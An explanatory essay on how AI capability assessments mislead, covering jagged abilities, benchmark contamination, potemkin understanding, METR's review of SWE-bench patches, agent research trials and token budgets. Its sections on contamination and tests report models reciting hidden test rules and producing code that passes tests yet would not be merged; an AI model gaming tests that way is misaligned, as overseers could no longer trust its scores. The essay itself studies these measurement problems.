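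Perrett and colleagues conclude that language models do not consistently perform at the level of human experts. Their results support this well for GPT-5.2 Codex on this task. Eight of the 20 programs either did not run or produced wildly wrong estimates. Although the sample is small, the true failure rate is probably between 19% and 64%. The best programs also fell short of the best human entries. One case is enough to refute a claim as broad as OpenAI's description of its model as "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

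The results are much weaker evidence about language models in general. Perrett and colleagues tested one model with one prompt, and OpenAI had released more advanced models by the time the paper appeared in June 2026. Running the prompt 20 times shows how much the model's answers to it vary, but the model could do much better or worse on a different task. The paper's introduction also claims that language models cannot reason, which the experiment did not test.

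The comparison with people may also have been unequal. Three of the programs failed to run at all, so apparently nobody had tested them first, while the human teams could test and revise their entries before the deadline. Perrett and colleagues expect the objection that better prompts would have helped, and reply that writing them takes expertise, so the person would deserve the credit for any improvement, not the model. That is a good argument against a prompt that names the right statistical method, but a poor one against telling the model to run its program on invented data and check whether the answers are plausible, because any manager could ask for that.

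The ready-made package explains much of the difference between the good and the bad programs. The model's results were respectable when human experts had already written the difficult part. MacAgentBench shows a similar pattern. One of its harnesses includes written recipes for common chores, and Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe. An agent working only from screenshots solved 55.9% of the same tasks. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse with the harness than without it. Two chores that look equally easy to a user can have very different success rates because somebody has written instructions for only one of them.

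### Likely and unlikely answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and this training may make it better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even when the task has only one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Embers of Autoregression*. In one task, the model had to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message. GPT-4, released in March 2023, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the correct answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

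A person who knew the rule might also be tempted to guess a likely word, but could easily apply the rule to an odd sentence. The drop therefore suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing the message. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did far better overall, but its accuracy still fell from about 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely.

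In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, the physicist and writer Bhatia (2026) describes a much more extreme case, which he produced by training a small language model to solve the 15-puzzle. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional program, and trained the model only on strings of tokens that gave the starting board followed by the moves. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorised their solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training data covered only a million starting boards.

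Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards would probably include none. The model reached nearly solved positions at the end of every solution, after a long series of moves, but it almost never started from one. It had learned a method that worked from the starting boards it was trained on, and the puzzles a person would consider easiest were the rarest among them.

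Because Bhatia controlled everything his model learned, it shows that this cause is enough to produce absurd errors, but not how many of commercial models' errors have the same cause. Commercial models' training text covers far more situations, including many easy ones, and they receive further training after learning to predict text. The effect also seems to have weakened, since in the planning tests described earlier, random names hurt the performance of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro much less than that of GPT-5.

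Unlikely answers may cause the most trouble when an easy question closely resembles a famous one. If a puzzle appears thousands of times in the training text, a model becomes very likely to give its usual answer. If someone then changes one detail that makes the puzzle trivial, the model is still likely to give the usual answer, which is now wrong. A person who has never seen the original puzzle doesn't have this problem.

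### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread widely on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many models recommended walking because the distance is so short, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Some answers added that walking would save fuel and provide exercise.

The software company Opper asked 53 models the question ten times each that month, and only five chose driving every time. It also had 10,000 people answer, and more than a quarter chose walking. The question is therefore a little less trivial than it looks, although people who answer an online poll may not pay much attention.

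These models could certainly have stated that a car wash needs a car. But the short distance strongly suggests walking, and the question never mentions that the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk*, a 2026 study of 14 models, tested this explanation with 500 similar questions. A small hint, such as emphasising the key object, raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. The hint added no new facts, so where it corrected an answer, the model must have had the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it.

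The researchers also removed the hidden condition from some questions, which made the obvious answer correct, and 12 of the 14 models did worse. Some of their right answers to the original questions evidently came from a general preference for the more cautious option. A model with that preference would recommend driving whether or not the car was needed. An assessor has to ask both versions to find out whether a model has noticed the condition. Asking only the well-known original is also becoming less useful because newer models may have been trained on it and its answer.

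Requests for help at work come with many unstated conditions. A person who asks an assistant to book a clinic appointment expects it not to mention a private calendar entry in its message to the clinic, and one ShellBench task checks for this. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, though it fits the ShellBench results for the older GPT-6 Astra. A mathematical problem usually states every condition that matters, so a model can be excellent at mathematics without being good at inferring conditions that are left unstated.

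### Training on answers that software can check

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, attributes uneven performance to reinforcement learning, which developers use after the first stage of training. A model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his argument that models have therefore improved faster in programming and mathematics than in writing or consulting, which have no clean measure of success.

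His account explains why language models' hardest achievements are mostly in mathematics and code. A hard theorem with a formal proof provides a clear training signal, unlike a tactful reply to a colleague.

This explanation works less well for easy questions that have definite answers. Software can check an answer about the number of mugs in a picture or the colour of a letter as easily as it can check a sum, so if models still fail at these questions, the reason cannot be that checking is impossible. Developers may have spent less effort on them because customers pay for working code. In that case, scores on *Humanity's First Exam* should rise quickly once developers train on similar questions, but models may not become more dependable at easy tasks that no benchmark covers. The progress Google reports is consistent with this, but general improvement in the models would look the same. Testing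 models on new, equally simple questions of unfamiliar kinds would help to distinguish training on similar questions from general improvement.

### Pictures and clocks

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, but Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that the software converts a picture into a list of numbers before the language model starts to reason. If the conversion loses the position of a small detail, or the model cannot extract it, the model works from the same faulty information however long it reasons.

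Clocks with hands are a good example because reading them takes little knowledge. In September 2025 Alek Safar tested 11 models on pictures of 180 clocks in a benchmark called ClockBench. People read about 89% of them correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 13%. When a model read the time correctly, it could usually answer further questions, such as what time it would be some hours later, so the weakness was mostly in reading the hands rather than reasoning about time. By the spring of 2026 the best model read about half of the clocks correctly, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

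Models fail different easy questions for different reasons, so a model may improve at one kind and not at another. The car-wash question doesn't involve perception, for example, and the unlikely messages in the cipher task contained no hidden conditions. To learn why a model failed, an assessor can change one thing at a time. If a model miscounts mugs in a picture but answers correctly when given a written list of them, it can count but has trouble perceiving the picture. If a hint fixes the answer, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it.

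### Why people misjudge the boundary

Uneven abilities would cause less trouble if users could tell which tasks a model does badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave jagged capability its name, tested whether professionals could tell. It included 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4 and some without AI.

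On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to make a recommendation to a company's head, and finding the correct one required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those who used GPT-4.

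The tasks looked similar in difficulty, and many consultants evidently didn't notice that they had moved from one kind to the other. The experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers designed this one so that the model would fail. It also tested a model from early 2023, and a current one might well solve the same case. Confident wrong answers can still mislead people on other tasks, although newer models may give fewer of them.

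Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a respondent had answered one question, then asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. From about 19,000 of these judgements on 79 tasks, they built a model of how people generalise and compared its predictions with how language models performed.

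As with chess, people expected language models to follow patterns that hold fairly well for humans, but models of that period did not follow them closely. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

Suppose, for example, that a correct answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $10. A weak model gives poor answers from the start, so nobody uses it or loses money. A stronger model answers one hard question very well, and its user then relies on it for 100 others, of which it gets 85 right. The user gains $85 and loses $150, for a net loss of $65. The stronger model is better at every question but leaves its user worse off, because the user trusts it more than its error rate justifies. At 95% accuracy, the user would gain $45 overall, so further improvement can reverse the result even if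 people's expectations stay the same.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether users are safe if they stick to easy questions. They compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4, on questions whose difficulty people had rated beforehand. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses the test, the questions cover simple arithmetic, scrambled words, geography, science and rearranging information, and 189 residents of the United States and Britain took part. Each question has 27 wordings.

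The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so human difficulty was of some use as a guide. But they made errors even on the easiest questions, and the larger models had improved more on hard questions than on easy ones. Newer models were also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they should have found manageable. Zhou and colleagues concluded that users could not identify any range of questions where it was safe to trust the models.

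That conclusion is about models from 2023 and earlier. In November 2026, the best models answered nearly all the questions on *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, though researchers had chosen those questions for their difficulty. Errors on easy questions have probably become much rarer, but rarer errors are harder to catch, because a person who has checked 50 correct answers in a row is likely to stop checking.

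People also base their impressions on different models. Karpathy observed in 2026 that some people had tried only the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, which he considered outdated, and had formed their opinion from silly mistakes. Others used the newest models in good harnesses for programming and research, and had seen enormous progress that year. He thought the two groups were talking past each other, The Decoder reports.

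Social media makes it harder to judge how common these errors are, because people share the most absurd failures. If a model gets an easy question wrong once in a thousand tries and a million people ask it, about a thousand will have a failure to post, and few of the other 999,000 will post a correct answer. The posts show that the model can fail on that question, but they would look much the same if it failed half the time.

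## How do assessments come to overestimate what a model can do?

Test scores often make models seem more capable than they are. A model may have seen the questions in training, give correct answers that it cannot apply, or pass because the grader checks too little. Even when none of this happens, the test may cover only the most clearly defined part of the job that assessors want to know about.

### Questions the model has seen before

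Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident. Developers train models on text collected from the web, where anyone can post a benchmark. Test questions can also end up in the exercises that developers use in later stages of training. A model that recalls an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out, so the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new questions.

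Researchers can look for contamination by changing the questions. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates so that software can swap in different names and numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists this work among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes to questions greatly shifted models' scores.

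Altered questions still lower the scores of recent models. The benchmark MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, for instance so that filenames must be lowercase. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint from November, reports the scores of two Chinese models on the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pass@1 fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

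Those drops only roughly measure how much familiarity helped. Some altered tasks may be harder than the originals, which would exaggerate the effect. But most of each task stayed the same, so a model that remembered the original would still have had an advantage. Training a model on many tasks that closely resemble the test can also cause such a drop, even if no questions leaked.

A model's answer is more telling when it states a rule that appears nowhere in the task. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent works on a computer and hidden tests check the result. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. The model stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

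An AI judge did the counting, and a model familiar with choral music might guess the usual ranges. But guessing is a less likely explanation because Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

The preprint's most direct evidence comes from base models, which have finished only the first stage of training. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. In one programming problem it reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

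To find out how much of each score rested on leaked questions, the researchers recalculated it with all of those questions marked wrong:

adjusted score = correct answers to questions that did not leak / all questions

| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

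ERNIE dropped from first place to last, but the adjusted score gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved unaided, so it is not an estimate of ability. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% because 80.1% of the questions had leaked. It therefore got about 86% of the remaining questions right (17.2 ÷ 19.9), not far below its original score. Only a test on new questions could show whether ERNIE could do most of the arithmetic anyway or had also seen the questions that it did not reproduce exactly.

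Even using new questions may not rule out a subtler form of contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for exercises that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for long stretches of identical text. No single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

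They then trained three models on data in which about four items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They had estimated that reworded test questions naturally occur in training data at about this rate. The models' scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the training data. Keeping part of a benchmark secret therefore doesn't fully protect it, because a model can learn the test's style of problem from the rest.

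In the other experiments, training on duplicates mostly did not improve scores on related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned the test rather than a general skill. This evidence is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so a gain in skill may not have shown up in its score. The search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's own data, so the experiment shows how much reworded questions can raise a score, but not that they raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR.

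Newer models can be more contaminated than older ones. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates contamination on a tax-law benchmark at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for the older GPT-4.1. Gemini also scored higher on one set of questions, 94.9% to 85.7%. A newer model should score higher even without contamination, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from contamination.

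### Correct definitions without the ability to use them

A model may correctly answer a question that never leaked into its training data and still lack the ability an examiner would infer from the answer. Exams for people depend on such inferences. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so an examiner may test only one of these abilities. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such inferences work for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

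They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and call the correct one f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model may answer every question on a test of a concept correctly and still misunderstand the concept in other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. People overestimate such a model when they assume that abilities that occur together in people must also occur together in machines. Early hopes that a machine that could play chess would be generally intelligent rested on the same assumption.

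"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept. If the definition was correct, the model then had to recognise examples, produce one under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a poem with the right rhyme. When asked about the poem, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

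The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly, but then failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 28% of the recognition examples wrong. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that nobody gave the test to people. The second objection is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but we can't tell from these how many of the other failures people would share. For the psychological biases, models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists supplied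 the correct answers, but other readers might reasonably disagree with some of them. The LessWrong post also objects that doubling the figures makes the failures look larger, but it mistakenly halves all three rates when only the one for recognition had been doubled.

To address the objection that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis with keystones that also required correct answers to several recognition questions. They found only modest improvement. But to count as understanding a concept, a model then had to answer ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Their framework treats any wrong answer as showing that the model's interpretation of the concept (f) differs from the correct one (f*), so it cannot distinguish an occasional slip from a real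 lack of competence.

In another of the paper's tests, models wrote an example of a concept and then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. The paper gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning largely fixes the problem, because o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a different test, in which a model writes questions, answers them and grades the answers. That test also asks for deliberately wrong answers, so a model may seem to misunderstand a concept when it has only failed to make an answer wrong.

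More recent results show that the gap between recognising something and applying it depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a person in a story knows or believes with how well they use that to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Across models, the gap on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On a second benchmark it never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at an applied task than at recognition. Some interventions closed part of the gap, so in those cases the models had at least some of the ability but had not been using it.

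### Code that passes the tests

Automatic graders can also accept work that a person would reject. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, a model changes an existing program and the grader runs a set of tests. The change passes if the tests succeed, even if it is badly written or breaks something the tests do not cover.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review such changes for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They judged 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or gave a reason for requesting improvements.

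Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic grader's scores still averaged 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates. The projects would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

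Many of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the original problem, and the automatic tests missed those faults. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, but METR's reviewers found a valid fix among the rejected changes for only one of 27 problems.

The comparison was not entirely realistic. The reviewers could not run the usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes, which would have made the models look worse. METR told the reviewers not to demand the new tests a project would normally expect, which favoured the models. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Its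 result refutes the narrower claim that a model scoring 60% on the benchmark would resolve 60% of such problems to a maintainer's satisfaction without further help.

### Research without a scoring rule

Software repairs start with a known problem, but in much research, part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of work, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's result as they would a conference submission. The answers were not yet public, so the model could not have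 seen them in training or found them online.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw, had six days to work on each of two questions, with $3,000 for calls to the model and additional funds for experiments. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude could search the web, rent processors, start other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments.

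The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But both sets of human reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They found the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support.

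Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had first considered, but gave up on them after small, inconclusive experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They left more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

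A better harness might have helped, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. That agent used a more realistic dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began testing a promising solution on a larger scale.

Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some leaders of the study had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a bias they disclosed. Still, many of the flaws are easy to verify. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The AI reviewers also raised many of the same criticisms, although they usually gave a milder verdict.

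Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators predicted what would happen. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which fits the two rejections reasonably well. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and this did not happen. The collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering, though most correctly expected the research to fall short.

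### Developers who felt faster

A model may do its part of a job well and still not save the user any time. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, recalls that the programmers thought AI was speeding them up. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

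The randomisation makes this better evidence than the programmers' impressions. Programmers can see how quickly a model produces code, but have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. They may also overlook the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. The result applies to experienced people working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, and AI might have helped a newcomer to the same projects much more.

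METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the programmers increasingly avoided working without AI.

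Some programmers refused to take part in the trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take two hours each and the other five still take ten, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial compares 60 hours without AI to 52 hours with it and finds a saving of only 13%.

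METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from working without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than in its first trial, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. Enthusiastic reports from the programmers can't settle that question, because the first trial showed how misleading such reports can be.

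### Why experts may still prefer the model's work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, seems to contradict these results. Models receive assignments based on real professional work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and often prefer the model's.

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. In GDPval, someone has already defined the assignment, gathered the files and decided what the finished product should look like. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to make many such decisions themselves, and did worst at them. An expert who prefers one of two reports also may not consider it ready to use. METR's reviewers applied a stricter standard by deciding whether they would accept a change into a project. METR suspects that its warning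 also applies to GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval.

Comparing finished products also leaves out the user's time. Suppose a professional needs T minutes to do a task alone, and c minutes to instruct a model and check its work. If the work is usable with probability p, and the professional otherwise starts again, the average time with the model is

c + (1 − p)T

A model saves a professional time only if giving it instructions and checking its work takes less time than the length of the task multiplied by the chance that the work is usable. For a two-hour task and a 60% chance, the limit is 72 minutes. If instructions and checking take 30 minutes, the average time per task falls from 120 minutes to 78, counting the time spent redoing unusable work. If they take 90 minutes, it rises to 138, although the model's work is just as good. A short memo may be quick to check, but a change to a large program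 can take longer because it can affect many other parts. The calculation also assumes that the professional catches every bad result, so it leaves out the consequences of missed errors.

### Have these gaps narrowed?

Developers often improve models so quickly that a documented weakness disappears within months, and an assessor who treats it as a lasting limit can soon be badly wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 difficult questions from a workshop. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once across 2,000 attempts, but only 15% of its attempts were correct. Four months after the workshop, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 in a single run.

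Test scores can rise rapidly without getting closer to performance at work. If a model's benchmark score rises from 50% to 90% and the share of its work that users accept rises from 25% to 50%, the model has become much more useful, but the gap between the two has grown from 25 to 40 percentage points.

The gap has narrowed most clearly in engineering. Agents in the two research projects handled problems that most of the surveyed collaborators had expected them to fail at. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent built and released an iPhone app. METR's reviewers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Poor code quality was a common reason for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Programmers have probably also begun to save time with AI, though the second trial could not establish how much.

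There is less sign of improvement elsewhere. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden test rules more often than the model it replaced, so contamination can get worse from one version to the next. In research, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Claude Opus 4.8's mistakes, but both models predate GPT-6 Astra. For code, METR's data suggest that reviewers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, which would mean the gap is widening. That difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counts only the models that led the benchmark at release.

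## How do assessments come to underestimate what a model can do?

Tests can also make models seem weaker than they are. A model may run out of tokens, run in a harness that doesn't suit it, or give a correct answer that the grader rejects. Even a sound result can mislead if the assessor tested only one model, and only once, or if better models have come out by the time people read it.

Several of these errors are failures of elicitation. Suppose that S(c) is a model's true success rate on a set of tasks under conditions c, which include the prompt, the tools, the harness and the token budget. The most that anyone could get out of the model is the highest value of S(c) over all possible conditions, so

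S(conditions tested) ≤ max S(c)

A measured score is therefore usually a lower bound on the model's best performance, but it doesn't show how much better the model could do, and a lucky run on a small test can exceed the true rate. Ordinary users may also get worse results than the test did, for example if a hospital runs the model in a basic harness with a small budget.

### Token budgets

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a budget of 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks. It had used up the budget before it wrote anything. When the researchers doubled the budget on two of the tasks, the agent passed all four runs, up from one of eight. The instructions still stated the old limit, so the improvement came from the extra tokens themselves. The 2,048-token limit in the planning study described earlier and the output limits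 in Apple's puzzle tests also raise doubt about whether a failure shows a lack of ability.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much larger token budgets help. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests. Each run had a limit of between 5 and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved.

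| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks done by typing commands | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
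| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly from model to model. In addition, the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than two extra problems solved per model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain for software. Raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This is compatible with the table, which measures the gain from the top of the range that testers usually allow, already 7 or 16 million tokens for these benchmarks. Most of the improvement comes before that point, so assessors miss it only if they stop well short of it, for example at one million tokens.

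McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, even if the model could not tell which one. A larger budget therefore also allowed more guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each was right, but only 9 when it was not. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone who can check answers, for instance by running code, could therefore obtain much of the measured gain, but someone who has to trust an expert system's reply to an open question could not.

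In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, testers from AISI and the security company Irregular recall that until recently, most models stopped improving early as their token budget grew, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. The models of November 2025 kept improving. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the expense adds up when testers repeat them over many tasks and models.

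Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a small fixed budget can hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of their successors as the budget grew. The newer models mostly solved harder problems and solved them more consistently, while their token use fell less regularly. AISI found the same pattern on its cybersecurity tasks. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. Over the previous year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Newer models did better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

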